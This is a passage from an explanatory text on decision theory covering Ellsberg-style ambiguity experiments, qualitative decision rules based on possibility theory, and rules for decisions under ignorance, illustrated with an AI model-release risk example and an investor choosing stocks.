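One possible cause is distrust, since an experimenter who fills an urn in secret might choose its contents to save money. But a fixed suspicion about the contents cannot explain the three-colour choices. A person who thinks that the experimenter put in very few black balls should choose red, and should also choose "red or yellow". To explain both popular choices, she would have to think that the contents depended on the bets she was going to be offered, with few black balls when black is the winning colour and few yellow balls when yellow is.

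An experimenter can address subjects' distrust by letting them choose which colour to bet on. If the urn is filled before they choose, nobody can have rigged it against their choice. Halevy did this, and so did Kuzmics and colleagues, who also had a randomly chosen subject draw the balls and let everyone inspect the boxes afterwards. The dislike of unknown odds persisted in both experiments, so distrust is unlikely to be its main cause.

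A more serious possibility is that people have difficulty with two-stage lotteries. One can think of the unknown urn as a lottery over its contents, followed by a draw. If nothing favours either colour, the two stages together give an even chance, but a person may not combine them correctly. Halevy tested this with four urns of ten balls each. At the University of British Columbia, 104 people bet for a prize of 2 Canadian dollars per urn, and another 38 bet for 20 dollars. They chose a colour for each urn and then stated the lowest price at which they would sell the bet. A computer generated a random offer and bought the bet if the offer was above that price. This procedure gives a person who ranks lotteries by expected utility a reason to state her true valuation.

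| Urn | Contents | Average price, $2 prize | Average price, $20 prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Five red and five black | $1.06 | $8.37 |
| 2 | Unknown | $0.88 | $6.66 |
| 3 | A ticket sets the number of red balls, from 0 to 10 | $0.93 | $7.25 |
| 4 | A ticket makes the balls all red or all black | $0.95 | $7.74 |

Urns 1, 3 and 4 all give an even chance of winning, but only 23 of the 142 people priced them equally. Of those 23, 22 also gave the unknown urn the same price as urn 1, compared with only 6 of the other 119. So nearly everyone who priced the unknown urn differently from urn 1 also priced known odds differently when they came in two stages. Missing information can't explain the different prices for known odds.

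No single account of this second mistake covers everyone who made it. About half of them tended to price urns 1 and 4 alike and urn 3 differently, as if they did not care when the uncertainty was resolved so long as it was resolved all at once. The others ranked the urns by how widely the possible contents varied.

The link may be weaker than it appears from these numbers. Halevy counted people as treating two urns alike only if they named exactly the same price for both, so a person whose prices varied by a few cents for no reason would fail both tests. The association remained when he removed the 17 people who priced every bet at half the prize. But Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido found a much weaker link in 2015, according to Kuzmics and colleagues. *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016) describes a similar experiment on students and policymakers. Most of them combined stated probabilities correctly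 if the probabilities were simple enough, and the link with ambiguity was much stronger when one of the two stages was a matter of judgement. So policymakers show the pattern too, and poor arithmetic is probably only part of the explanation.

### Whether people change their minds

When Allais showed Savage in 1952 that his choices violated the sure-thing principle, Savage reconsidered, decided he had made a mistake, and changed his choices. If most people would do the same, such violations would be weak evidence against the principle.

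In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested this on 29 people with choices like those of Allais. People who had violated the principle read an argument for it, people who had obeyed it read Allais's argument against it, and then everyone chose again. Violations remained the most common pattern, but the sample was small and the choices were hypothetical. A later repeat with 147 subjects, who could win real money, found that about 41% violated the principle both before and after reading. However, 32 of the 60 people who had violated the principle switched to obeying it, and 31 of the 87 who had obeyed it switched to the choices Allais defended.

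In 2022, Nielsen and Rehbeck obtained a result closer to Savage's view by first asking people whether they wanted their choices to follow the principle. About 83% did, but three quarters of those people then broke it. When they saw the conflict, 34% of them changed their choices and 16% gave up the principle. People who like a rule in the abstract may therefore drop it once they see what it requires, though here more of them changed their choices instead.

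These experiments used stated probabilities, so they can test whether people accept the sure-thing principle but not whether they would abandon a dislike of unknown odds. Ellsberg reported informally that people rarely abandoned it, which is suggestive but weak evidence.

### Raiffa's coin

Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at Harvard, found the popular choices tempting but thought that people should resist them. His argument uses a fair coin to mix two bets, as in Anscombe and Aumann's framework. In the two-urn problem, if you may bet on either colour from the unknown urn, you can let the coin pick the colour. You then have an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so paying extra for the known urn would waste money.

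The same device works on the three-colour urn. Consider two plans:

| Plan | If the ball is red | If it is black | If it is yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, bet on red; tails, bet on "black or yellow" | Win on heads | Win on tails | Win on tails |
| Heads, bet on black; tails, bet on "red or yellow" | Win on tails | Win on heads | Win on tails |

Someone with the popular preferences prefers the first plan's bet whether the coin lands heads or tails, so it seems that she must prefer the first plan. Yet both plans give an even chance of winning whatever the colour of the ball, so they are equally good.

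A defender of the popular preferences can reject the step from the bets to the plans, because it relies on independence, which people who dislike unknown odds do not accept. In the second plan, the two uncertain bets offset each other. If there are few black balls, the bet on black is poor, but there are many yellow balls, so the bet on "red or yellow" is good. She can therefore regard the plans as equally good before the toss and still prefer red to black when there is no coin. But once the coin has landed heads, she holds only the bet on black and would like to swap it for one on red. Whether she should then keep to the plan is a question about decisions made in stages.

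I find this reply convincing for the three-colour urn but not for the two-urn problem, where anyone who can choose the colour can get known odds by tossing a coin to pick it. Ellsberg noted that his own questions never let people choose both the colour and the urn. Real decisions rarely offer that kind of choice either. A developer deciding whether to release a model cannot arrange to profit from serious misuse if a coin lands tails. Tossing a coin to decide whether to release the model would only halve the developer's chance of facing the unknown odds.

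Kuzmics and colleagues tested whether people use this kind of protection when they have it. Their known urn held 49 white and 51 red balls, and their unknown urn held 100 green or yellow balls. A winning bet on white, green or yellow paid $10. Before betting, subjects would see two balls drawn with replacement from the unknown urn, and they had to say in advance how they would bet after each possible result.

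Suppose that one ball is green and the other is yellow. Whatever the urn contains, green is as likely to come first as yellow, so the order works like Raiffa's coin. A subject can bet on green if green came first and on yellow if yellow did. If the share of green balls is g, her chance of winning after a mixed result is

½g + ½(1 − g) = ½,

which is better than the 49% chance of winning on white. A plan to bet on white after both mixed results is therefore dominated, apart from the trivial case in which all the balls are the same colour and mixed results never happen.

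Of the 27 subjects, 18 chose dominated plans, and 17 of those planned to bet on white after both mixed results. Fifteen of those 17 also said they would have bet on white without seeing any draws, compared with 2 of the 9 subjects whose plans fitted some probabilities. The same motive seems to lie behind both choices. If so, the standard models of ambiguity aversion do not describe it, because a person who fits those models never chooses a dominated act.

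This experiment is small, and its task is harder than the original one. The mistake also cost little, since one percentage point of chance at a $10 prize is worth ten cents. But Jabarian and Lazarus (2022) found similar behaviour with a simpler bet, which pays if two balls drawn with replacement from the same urn match in colour. The known urn has equal numbers of each colour, which gives a 50% chance of winning. Any unequal split gives a higher chance, for example 58% for 70–30, so the unknown urn is at least as good. Kuzmics and colleagues report that 55% of the subjects still chose the known urn.

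### A mistake, or a judgement about evidence

Those who think the pattern is a mistake argue that a probability based on everything you know already accounts for the chance that things go badly, so giving extra weight to the bad possibilities counts them twice. On this view, people need practice in applying the axioms, as Raiffa recommended.

Ellsberg imagines an opponent of this view who replies that he would back his best guess "if we were betting with pennies", but knows how little evidence supports it. Two estimates of 50% can rest on very different evidence, such as a thousand spins of a wheel and a hunch. Ellsberg called this difference ambiguity, which depends on how much evidence there is, how reliable it is and how far it agrees. When ambiguity is high, he thought it sensible to prefer acts whose expected value changes little across the probabilities that remain reasonable, provided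 this doesn't give up too much expected value under the best guess. He turned this into a rule for choosing, and argued that following it doesn't make preferences circular or lead people to choose dominated acts.

The experiments with dominated bets make it hard to use common behaviour as support for this view. Many subjects avoided the unknown urn even when doing so gave them no protection, which a rule like Ellsberg's would not advise. Halevy and Feltkamp suggested a possible source of this habit. Suppose you bet on red twice from the same urn. With five red and five black balls, you have a 25% chance of losing both bets. If the number of red balls is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, you have a 35% chance of losing both and a 35% chance of winning both. A cautious person has good reason to avoid that extra spread. Outside the laboratory, one unknown quantity often affects many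 outcomes at once, so people may learn to avoid unknown odds and then do so even in a single draw, where it makes no difference.

This explanation is incomplete, because Yang and Yao devised a pair of draws in 2017 for which the known urn had the greater spread, and between 27% and 52% of subjects, depending on the version, still chose against the theory. Even so, the explanation suggests that the urn is a poor example for defending ambiguity aversion. Subjects can easily get an even chance by tossing a coin to choose between the two colours, and they lose little by treating the odds as even from the start. The defence is stronger where no such symmetry exists and one unknown fact will decide many outcomes together. A model release is one such case, because a model that gives serious help to one attacker can give it to all of them.

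Ellsberg pointed out a drawback of this view. People usually know more about the odds of what they already do, so a dislike of ambiguity favours the status quo over innovation, sometimes even when the status quo is very risky. He also thought that confidence about familiar risks could be self-deception. He would not call people who made the choices he described irrational, and he included himself among them, but he admitted that conversations with the economist Thomas Schelling had raised doubts. The question is still open, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to the claim that expected utility theory describes all rational preferences.

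### Running the test on your own choices

The three-colour urn is a good first test because it takes a minute and nothing depends on the answer. The two-urn test can then be adapted to the event that matters, with a wheel in place of the known urn. Suppose a manager at the developer has to judge whether the new model would give attackers serious help. A tester offers her a modest prize, worth about the same to her whether or not the event is true, and names a referee who will later decide whether it was. The tester then uses Anscombe and Aumann's method to find the chance on the wheel that matches a bet on the event, and the chance that matches a bet against it.

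If any probability fits her choices, the two chances add up to 100%. Suppose, with invented figures, that she names 1% for the event and 94% against it. The first answer implies a 1% chance of serious help, and the second implies 6%. If serious help would lead to serious misuse, the earlier break-even point of about 3.2% lies between these two figures, so the advice to release or hold back would depend on which question she was asked. A total above 100% would also fit no probability, and would suggest that she likes unknown odds.

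The next step is to find out what causes the missing 5%. She may suspect that whoever offers the bets has seen test results that she hasn't, in which case an outsider should offer them. She may also have trouble with chances in two stages. One way to check is to have her compare a wheel that wins 2% of the time with a coin toss between a wheel that never wins and one that wins 4% of the time. The two options are equally good, so if she clearly prefers the first, some of the gap may be unrelated to the model. The last test is a choice between a wheel that wins 49% of the time and a coin toss that decides whether she bets on the event or against it. The coin toss gives her a 50% chance of winning whatever the truth about the model, so if she takes the wheel, she gives up a better chance without gaining any protection.

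After these checks, the adviser should show her the two original answers side by side, with the arguments for and against revising them, and let her answer again on another day. If she makes her answers consistent, the adviser can use the resulting probability, as far as the evidence supports it. If she understands the conflict and keeps both answers, a single figure will misrepresent her view, and the adviser should work with the range from 1% to 6% instead.

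## Ranking acts when events can only be compared as more or less likely

A manager who cannot assign probabilities to events may still be able to rank them from most to least likely. She may also be able to rank outcomes from best to worst without knowing how much she prefers one to another. With only these rankings, she cannot use expected utility, which requires numbers for both. In the 1990s, researchers in artificial intelligence looked for decision rules that needed only rankings, because people often cannot supply the numbers.

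### Choosing the act that is more likely to do better

Dubois, Fargier and Prade (1997), in *Decision-Making under Ordinal Preferences and Comparative Uncertainty*, study the rule that comes to mind first. Write [f ≥ g] for the event that act f turns out at least as well as act g. This event contains every state in which f's outcome is at least as good as g's. The rule is:

f is at least as good as g if and only if [f ≥ g] is at least as likely as [g ≥ f].

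If [f ≥ g] is strictly more likely than [g ≥ f], f is strictly better than g. States in which the two acts tie belong to both events, so they cancel out when the ranking of events is additive. The comparison then depends only on whether f is more likely to beat g or g is more likely to beat f. This is called the lifting rule because it lifts a ranking of events and a ranking of outcomes to a ranking of acts. Bouyssou and Pirlot (2005), in *On some ordinal models for decision making under uncertainty*, call it likely dominance.

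A town that uses the rule to decide whether to build a sea wall only has to judge whether a serious flood is more likely than not. It is better off with the wall if there is a flood and with the money if there isn't, so it builds the wall if it judges a flood more likely than no flood, however much damage the flood would do.

The lifting rule never weighs likelihood against value. Expected utility does, so a large enough benefit can make up for a small chance of getting it. Such trade-offs assume commensurability, which means that a person can measure likelihood and value against each other. Fargier and Perny (1999), in *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption*, drop this assumption. Their main axiom requires that a person's preference between two acts depend only on which act has the better outcome in each state. If she can also compare any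 two outcomes, and ranks them the same way whichever event occurs, as Savage's P3 requires, then her preferences must follow the lifting rule for some ranking of events. Anyone who accepts these conditions must therefore accept the rule's defects.

### Three acts in a circle

The first defect is that the rule can rank acts in a circle. Dubois and colleagues give an example with six states and three acts. It ranks events by ordinary probabilities, so the ranking is a qualitative probability and has all the consistency that Savage's first five postulates require.

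| State | Likelihood | Act f | Act g | Act h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 2/9 | 5 | 0 | −25 |
| State 2 | 1/9 | 100 | −15 | 0 |
| State 3 | 1/9 | 0 | 100 | −40 |
| State 4 | 2/9 | 0 | −10 | 20 |
| State 5 | 1/9 | −10 | 0 | 40 |
| State 6 | 2/9 | −10 | 10 | 0 |

Act f does better than g in states 1, 2 and 4, which have a combined likelihood of 5/9, against 4/9 for the other three states. Act g does better than h in states 1, 3 and 6, again by 5/9 to 4/9. But h does better than f in states 4, 5 and 6, also by 5/9 to 4/9. The rule therefore ranks f above g, g above h, and h above f, so whichever of the three a person chooses, it ranks another higher.

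Within each state, only the order of the three acts' outcomes matters. In state 2, f's outcome would count just as much against g's if it were −14 instead of 100. If we treat the numbers as utilities, the expected utilities are about 8.9 for f, 9.4 for g and −1.1 for h, yet the rule favours h over f.

The Marquis de Condorcet described the same circle in voting in the eighteenth century. If each state is treated as a voter who ranks the acts by their outcomes in that state, and whose vote counts in proportion to the state's likelihood, the lifting rule is majority voting between two acts at a time. Each of the six possible rankings of three acts appears in exactly one of the six states. The orders f-g-h, g-h-f and h-f-g have two votes each, and their reversals have one each. Most votes therefore put f above g, g above h, and h above f.

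Fargier and Perny show that three equally likely states are enough to produce a cycle. Let outcome x be better than y, and y better than z. In the three states, f yields x, y and z, g yields y, z and x, and h yields z, x and y. The lifting rule ranks f above g, g above h, and h above f, because in each pair the first act has the better outcome in two of the three states. Yet all three acts are the same lottery, with a one-third chance of each outcome. A person can therefore assign a probability to every state, follow the lifting rule, and still strictly prefer one of two acts that are the same lottery.

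Fargier and Perny see some value in this for describing behaviour, because people's preferences are sometimes cyclic. It is much less useful as advice. The rule satisfies the sure-thing principle, since states in which two acts agree have no effect on the comparison, but it violates P1, the postulate that requires transitivity.

### What it takes to prevent the circle

One might keep the rule and allow only rankings of events that never lead to circular preferences. Dubois and colleagues require strict preference to be transitive, which excludes nearly all ordinary probabilities.

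To see why, take three events A, B and C that do not overlap, and suppose that A is more likely than B and also more likely than C. Let x again be better than y, and y better than z, and consider these acts:

| Act | If A occurs | If B occurs | If C occurs | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | x | y | y | y |
| g | y | x | y | y |
| h | z | x | x | y |

Act f does better than g if A occurs and worse if B occurs, so f is better than g under the rule. Act g does better than h if A occurs and worse if C occurs, so g is better than h. Transitivity then requires f to be better than h. But f does better than h only if A occurs, and worse if B or C occurs, so A must be more likely than "B or C".

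An event that is more likely than B and more likely than C must therefore be more likely than the two combined. Repeating the argument shows that a state more likely than each of the others must be more likely than all the others together. Probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% break this condition, because 40% is less than the combined 60% of the other two. A few lopsided assignments meet it. In an example from Fargier and Perny, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% produce no circle, because the first state is more likely than the other two combined.

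The rankings that fit belong to possibility theory, a way of representing uncertainty that Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1978. Each state has a level of plausibility π, and only the order of the levels matters. An event is as plausible as its most plausible state:

Π(A) = the highest π(s) of any state s in A.

Levels of plausibility, unlike probabilities, do not add up across states. With such a ranking, f is better than g if the most plausible state in which f does better is more plausible than every state in which g does better. Less plausible states therefore matter only when the acts tie in the most plausible one. Strictly speaking, the conditions lead to a family of possibility orderings, and Dubois and colleagues need one more condition to reduce it to a single ordering.

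Possibility orderings lead to strange choices among bets. If all six faces of a die are equally plausible, then "1 to 5" is exactly as plausible as "6". A person who follows the rule is indifferent between betting on 1 to 5 and betting on 6, and between betting on 6 and betting on 1. Yet she prefers betting on 1 to 5 over betting on 1, because the first bet wins whenever the second does and also wins on 2 to 5. Her indifference is therefore not transitive, although her strict preferences are.

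The philosopher David Lewis described such orderings in 1973, and researchers often use them to study default reasoning, in which people draw conclusions that they may later withdraw. For example, someone who hears that an animal is a bird concludes that it flies, then withdraws the conclusion on hearing that it is a penguin. Such reasoning assumes that things are as normal as the information allows. Someone who reasons this way and accepts each of two statements also accepts that both are true together.

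This is convenient in logic but dangerous when the conclusions are uncertain. Suppose a cook has a dozen eggs and thinks each one is more likely to be fresh than rotten. He must then treat "all twelve are fresh" as more likely than "at least one is rotten". But if each egg has an independent 10% chance of being rotten, the chance that all twelve are fresh is only about 28%. A developer would make the same mistake if it thought each of twelve safeguards was more likely to hold than to fail and concluded that all of them would probably hold.

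Fargier and Perny describe the result in terms of voting. If strict preference is transitive, exactly one group of states works like an oligarchy. An act that does better than another in every state of the group is the better act, whatever happens in the other states. When each of two acts does better in some state of the group, neither is strictly better. If no state is more plausible than any other, the group contains all the states, and the rule reduces to dominance. If indifference must also be transitive and the person must be able to compare any two acts, a single state works like a dictator. A second state matters only when the acts tie in the first, a third only when they tie in both, and so on. No two states that the person considers possible can then be equally plausible, so she cannot express ignorance about which of them is true.

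### Risky or indecisive omelettes

Dubois and colleagues apply the rule to Savage's cook, who can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer, or throw it away. If he thinks the egg is more likely to be fresh, the bowl is best, because it gives the best outcome when the egg is fresh. If he thinks it is more likely to be rotten, throwing it away is best. If he thinks neither is more likely, all three acts are equally good. He never has a reason to prefer the saucer, even though a sensible person in doubt would use it. They predict that a cook who follows the rule will have "many starving days" and throw away many good eggs.

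Following the rule can greatly reduce expected utility. With the utilities invented earlier for this example and a 49% chance that the egg is rotten, the bowl has an expected utility of 51 and the saucer about 85, but a cook who follows the rule still uses the bowl.

This is why Dubois and colleagues call the method either "very risky" or hardly decisive. When one state is more plausible than the rest, a person who follows the rule acts as if it were true and gives up nothing to protect herself in case it is false. When several states are equally plausible, she often has no preference. In the release example, a developer would release its model whenever serious help to attackers was less likely than not. With the invented utilities of 1 and −30, a 49% chance of misuse gives release an expected utility of about −14.2, but the rule would still rank it above holding back.

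Later papers strengthened the result but did not remove the difficulty. *Qualitative decision theory* (2002) again derives possibility orderings, this time from a version of Savage's theory with finitely many states and a partial ranking of acts. It reaches a similar conclusion, that some of the resulting rules are not very decisive and others lead to overconfident decisions. *Qualitative Decision Theory with preference relations and comparative uncertainty* (Dubois, Fargier and Perny, 2003) adds two conditions, unanimity and anonymity, which have counterparts in voting. Likelihood must then take the form of a necessity measure, which counts an event as certain to the extent that its opposite is implausible.

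Fargier and Perny had already tried to weaken the assumptions. One option is to require transitivity only among acts that people could perform, since many acts are imaginary. This doesn't help if the feasible acts include every way of assigning three outcomes to three states. Another option is to allow some failures of transitivity and forbid only cycles in preference, but then at least one state has a veto.

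A more promising proposal is to drop the axiom that the ranking of two acts depends only on which does better in each state. Instead, f is at least as good as g if, for every outcome x, f is at least as likely as g to yield x or something better. This comparison is transitive and needs no numbers, and it ranks the three acts in the three-state circle as equally good, as it should. But it often leaves acts unranked. Only the bowl can produce a six-egg omelette with no saucer to wash, and only the saucer guarantees both an omelette and no wasted good eggs, so the cook cannot use this comparison to rank them.

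### Putting likelihood and value on one scale

Another way out is to accept commensurability but still do without real measurement. In their paper on Sugeno integrals, Dubois and colleagues put likelihood and value on a single ordered scale with finitely many levels. The value of an act is the highest level at which a person is at least that confident of an outcome at least that good. With σ for confidence and F for the event that the outcome reaches level λ, the formula is

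value of f = the highest min(λ, σ(F)) over all levels λ.

The formula uses the minimum and maximum where expected utility uses multiplication and addition. A cautious person can measure her confidence in an event by how implausible its opposite is.

The omelette example can use an invented scale from 0 to 5 for both outcomes and plausibility. The six possible outcomes take the six levels in order, from 0 for no omelette to 5 for a six-egg omelette with no washing-up. Suppose a fresh egg is fully plausible, at level 5, and let the plausibility of a rotten one vary.

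| Plausibility of a rotten egg | Bowl | Saucer | Throw away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The cook now uses the saucer when he is in serious doubt and the bowl when he has no doubt, which is much better advice than the lifting rule gives. In between, the two acts tie at three of the six levels because so few levels are available. Dubois and Fargier (2003), in *Qualitative decision rules under uncertainty*, list this coarseness as a defect of rules that use a common scale, alongside the indecision and overconfidence of other qualitative rules.

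The common scale also requires a judgement that neither ranking contains. Fargier and Perny consider two states, the first more plausible than the second. Act f yields the best of four outcomes in the first state and the worst in the second, while act g yields the second-best in the first state and the third-best in the second. Suppose the states have plausibilities of 1 and 0.5. If the outcomes have values of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the cautious version of the rule gives f a value of 0.4 and g a value of 0.3. If the values are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, f gets 0.6 and g gets 0.7. The states and outcomes are ranked the same way in both cases, but the outcomes lie below 0.5 in the first case and above it in the second, and this determines whether the less plausible state counts. A person has to say how bad an outcome must be before a less plausible state is worth worrying about, and it isn't obvious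 how she would find out.

The method also gives up the sure-thing principle and keeps only weaker forms of P3 and P4. Improving an outcome may make no difference. In one of the paper's examples, the organisers of a game replace the prize, a trip to the seaside, with a trip to the mountains, which the player likes less. Under the rule, the game is worth either as much as before or as much as the mountain trip. Under expected utility, the game would lose some value, and it would be worth less than the mountain trip because the player might not win.

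### Adding numbers for utility

Bouyssou and Pirlot attribute the lifting rule's peculiarity to how little it uses the size of differences between outcomes. In their general model, a person measures how much better or worse one act is than another in each state, then combines these differences. Expected utility combines them as a weighted sum. The lifting rule also fits the model, but it uses little more than whether one act is better than, equal to or worse than the other in each state.

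People can often describe outcomes more precisely than likelihoods. A town may have good estimates of flood damage but know only that a small flood is more likely than a large one. Suppose a person has utilities whose differences are meaningful and can rank the states from most to least likely, but has no probabilities. Any ranking of single states is consistent with some assignment of probabilities, so the conflict that Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found among larger events cannot arise.

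Two acts, f and g, can be compared by listing the states from most to least likely and calculating each act's average utility over the first state, then over the first two, and so on to the end of the list. If each of f's averages is at least as high as the matching average for g, f has at least as high an expected utility under every probability assignment that fits the ranking. If any of f's averages is lower, g has a higher expected utility under some assignment that fits the ranking.

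The proof uses a few simple assignments. Let p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … ≥ pₙ be any probabilities that fit the ranking. Consider the assignment that gives a probability of 1/k to each of the first k states and zero to the rest. Under it, an act's expected utility is its kth running average, Aₖ. There are n such assignments, one for each k, and they are the extreme points, or corners, of the set of all assignments that fit. Give the kth corner a weight of

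wₖ = k(pₖ − pₖ₊₁), where pₙ₊₁ = 0.

None of the weights is negative, because the probabilities never increase along the list, and the weights add up to 1. If we mix the corners in these proportions, state j receives (pⱼ − pⱼ₊₁) + (pⱼ₊₁ − pⱼ₊₂) + … + pₙ, which equals pⱼ. The mixture therefore reproduces the original probabilities, and

EU(f) = w₁A₁(f) + w₂A₂(f) + … + wₙAₙ(f).

For example, probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% give weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. If each running average of f is at least as high as the corresponding average of g, then so is every weighted sum of them. Conversely, if f's kth running average is lower than g's, the kth corner is a probability assignment that fits the ranking and under which g is better than f.

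Comparisons of this kind go back to Fishburn (1965), who examined in *Analysis of Decisions with Incomplete Knowledge of Probabilities* how inequalities and bounds on probabilities could fully or partially order expected utilities.

An example in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2019) shows how much the test can achieve. An investor must choose among stocks whose payoffs depend on which of three economic scenarios occurs. The table leaves out a fifth stock, which f1 dominates, and treats the payoffs as utilities. Suppose the investor thinks scenario 1 is at least as likely as scenario 2, and scenario 2 at least as likely as scenario 3.

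| Stock | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Average over 1 | Average over 1 and 2 | Average over all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 37 | 25 | 23 | 37 | 31 | 28.3 |
| f2 | 49 | 70 | 2 | 49 | 59.5 | 40.3 |
| f3 | 4 | 96 | 1 | 4 | 50 | 33.7 |
| f4 | 22 | 76 | 25 | 22 | 49 | 41 |

No stock in the table dominates another. But each of the three running averages of f2 is higher than the corresponding average of f1 and f3, so the investor can discard f1 and f3 without knowing any probabilities. Of the remaining two stocks, f2 has the higher first two averages and f4 has the higher last one, so the investor cannot choose between them using only the ranking of scenarios.

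A little more information can settle the choice between f2 and f4. Stock f2 pays 27 more than f4 in scenario 1, 6 less in scenario 2 and 23 less in scenario 3. Because scenario 3 is no more likely than scenario 2, f4 compares best with f2 when the two scenarios are equally likely, which makes its average advantage across them 14.5. Even then, f4 has the higher expected utility only if 14.5(1 − p₁) > 27p₁, so p₁, the probability of scenario 1, must be below about 35%. An investor who is confident that scenario 1 is at least 35% likely should choose f2. Under the lifting rule she would choose f4 even if scenario 1 were 45% likely, because f4 pays more in the other two scenarios.

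The test needs the full ranking of states. If the investor knows only that scenario 1 is the most likely, she cannot rule out that scenarios 1 and 3 each have probability one half. In that case f1 has an expected utility of 30, against 25.5 for f2 and 23.5 for f4, so she can no longer discard f1. Alon and Lehrer (2012), in *Subjective multi-prior probability*, characterise the incomplete comparisons of events that amount to agreement among a set of probabilities. One event counts as at least as likely as another only if every probability in the set ranks them that way.

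The numbers for utility matter too. Podinovski (2014), in *Decision making under uncertainty with unknown utility function and rank-ordered probabilities*, considers a person who can rank the states but knows only that more of a good is better. His method ranks acts only partially, as we can see by applying the same corners to Denœux's stocks and treating the payoffs as money. For f to be at least as good as g whatever the utilities, its payoffs over the first k scenarios, sorted from highest to lowest, must be at least as high as g's at every position, for every k. Over all three scenarios, f2 pays 70, 49 and 2, while f1 pays 37, 25 and 23. The lowest payoff of f2 is below that of f1, so a sufficiently cautious investor might prefer f1. Stock f3 can't be eliminated either, because only f3 can pay 96. The ranking of scenarios therefore eliminates none of the stocks when only the order of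 the payoffs matters, although it eliminates two when the payoffs are utilities.

Judging that serious help to attackers is less likely than not does not settle the release decision. With the invented utilities, the running averages are 1 and −14.5 for release, and 0 and 0 for holding back, so neither act is better under every probability that fits. A finer comparison can settle it. The developer imagines a fair wheel with 30 slots and divides the state "the model would not give attackers serious help" into 30 states, one for each slot where the wheel might stop. If the developer judges that serious help is no more likely than any one of these states, the running average for release stays at 1 through the first 30 states and falls to (30 × 1 − 30)/31 = 0 when the harmful state is included. Release is therefore at least as good as holding back under every probability that fits. The developer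 can thus establish that the risk is no higher than the earlier break-even point of 1 in 31 without naming a probability.

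## Ranking acts when nothing is known about likelihood

A person may be unable to judge even which of two events is more likely. Denœux's investor eliminated two of her four stocks by ranking three economic scenarios from most to least likely. If she has no grounds for that ranking, she knows only what each stock pays in each scenario, and none of the four dominates another. Theorists call this a decision under ignorance.

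### Five rules that disagree

Write u(f, s) for the utility of act f in state s. The best-known rules for decisions under ignorance are these:

- Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald proposed, ranks each act by its worst outcome, the lowest u(f, s) over all states s.
- Maximax ranks each act by its best outcome, the highest u(f, s).
- Hurwicz's rule, which the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951, ranks each act by α × (its worst outcome) + (1 − α) × (its best outcome). The number α lies between 0 and 1 and is called the pessimism index.
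- Laplace's rule, named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, treats the n states as equally likely and ranks each act by its average utility, [u(f, s₁) + … + u(f, sₙ)]/n.
- Minimax regret, which Savage proposed in 1951, uses the shortfall of an act from the best available act in the same state. The regret is r(f, s) = (the highest u(g, s) of any available act g) − u(f, s). The rule ranks each act by its largest regret, and the smallest is best.

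Maximin and maximax use only the order of the utilities. The other three also use their differences.

Denœux applies all five to the investor's stocks, with a pessimism index of 0.5.

| Stock and its payoffs in scenarios 1, 2 and 3 | Worst | Best | Hurwicz | Average | Regret in each scenario | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 (37, 25, 23) | 23 | 37 | 30 | 28.3 | 12, 71, 2 | 71 |
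| f2 (49, 70, 2) | 2 | 70 | 36 | 40.3 | 0, 26, 23 | 26 |
| f3 (4, 96, 1) | 1 | 96 | 48.5 | 33.7 | 45, 0, 24 | 45 |
| f4 (22, 76, 25) | 22 | 76 | 49 | 41 | 27, 20, 0 | 27 |

The result is five different rankings.

| Rule | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | f1 | f4 | f2 | f3 |
| Maximax | f3 | f4 | f2 | f1 |
| Hurwicz | f4 | f3 | f2 | f1 |
| Laplace | f4 | f2 | f3 | f1 |
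| Minimax regret | f2 | f4 | f3 | f1 |

Every stock comes first under at least one rule, and f1, the maximin choice, comes last under the other four. Under Hurwicz's rule, f3 comes first if the pessimism index α is below about 0.49, f4 from there to 0.975, and f1 above that. f2 never comes first under this rule, because f4 has both a better best outcome and a better worst outcome, but f2 does minimise the largest regret.

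An investor can find her own pessimism index, α, with a simple comparison. Suppose one stock pays 100 in one scenario and 0 in another, and she would exchange it for a sure payment of 30 but no less. Then 100(1 − α) = 30, so her α is 0.7. She has no similar test for deciding whether to use Hurwicz's rule.

### What goes wrong with each rule

Suppose a broker offers the investor one more stock, which pays 0, 100 and 0 in the three scenarios. The best available payoff in scenario 2 rises from 96 to 100, so the largest regret of f2 rises from 26 to 30. The largest regret of f4 occurs in scenario 1 and stays at 27. Under minimax regret she now prefers f4 to f2, even though she would not buy the new stock, whose largest regret is 49. She switches although the offer is not evidence about which scenario will occur. The switch might make sense if it were, for example if brokers offered such stocks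 only when they expected scenario 2.

Calculating regret for only two acts at a time removes the dependence on the menu, but it can rank acts in a circle. Suppose three acts pay (0, 4, 10), (4, 10, 0) and (10, 0, 4). Between the first two, the first has a largest regret of 6 and the second has one of 10, so the first is better. By the same margins, the second is better than the third and the third is better than the first.

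Laplace's rule depends on how finely one divides the states. Denœux splits scenario 1 into "scenario 1 occurs and there is life on Mars" and "scenario 1 occurs and there is no life on Mars". The stocks pay the same in both. With four states, the averages become 30.5 for f1, 42.5 for f2, 26.25 for f3 and 36.25 for f4, so the investor now chooses f2 instead of f4. If she then learned that Mars was lifeless, she would go back to f4.

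Under maximin, a slightly better worst case outweighs any gain in other states, however large. The rule ranks a sure payoff of 1 above an act that pays 0 in one state and 1,000,000 in all the others. Among the stocks, it ranks f1 above f4 because their worst payoffs are 23 and 22, although f4 pays 51 more in scenario 2. Maximin makes sense against an opponent who chooses the state to hurt you, as in games where one player's gain is the other's loss, but the economy is not such an opponent. Maximax makes the reverse mistake, ranking an act that pays 100 in one state and nothing in the rest above a sure 99.

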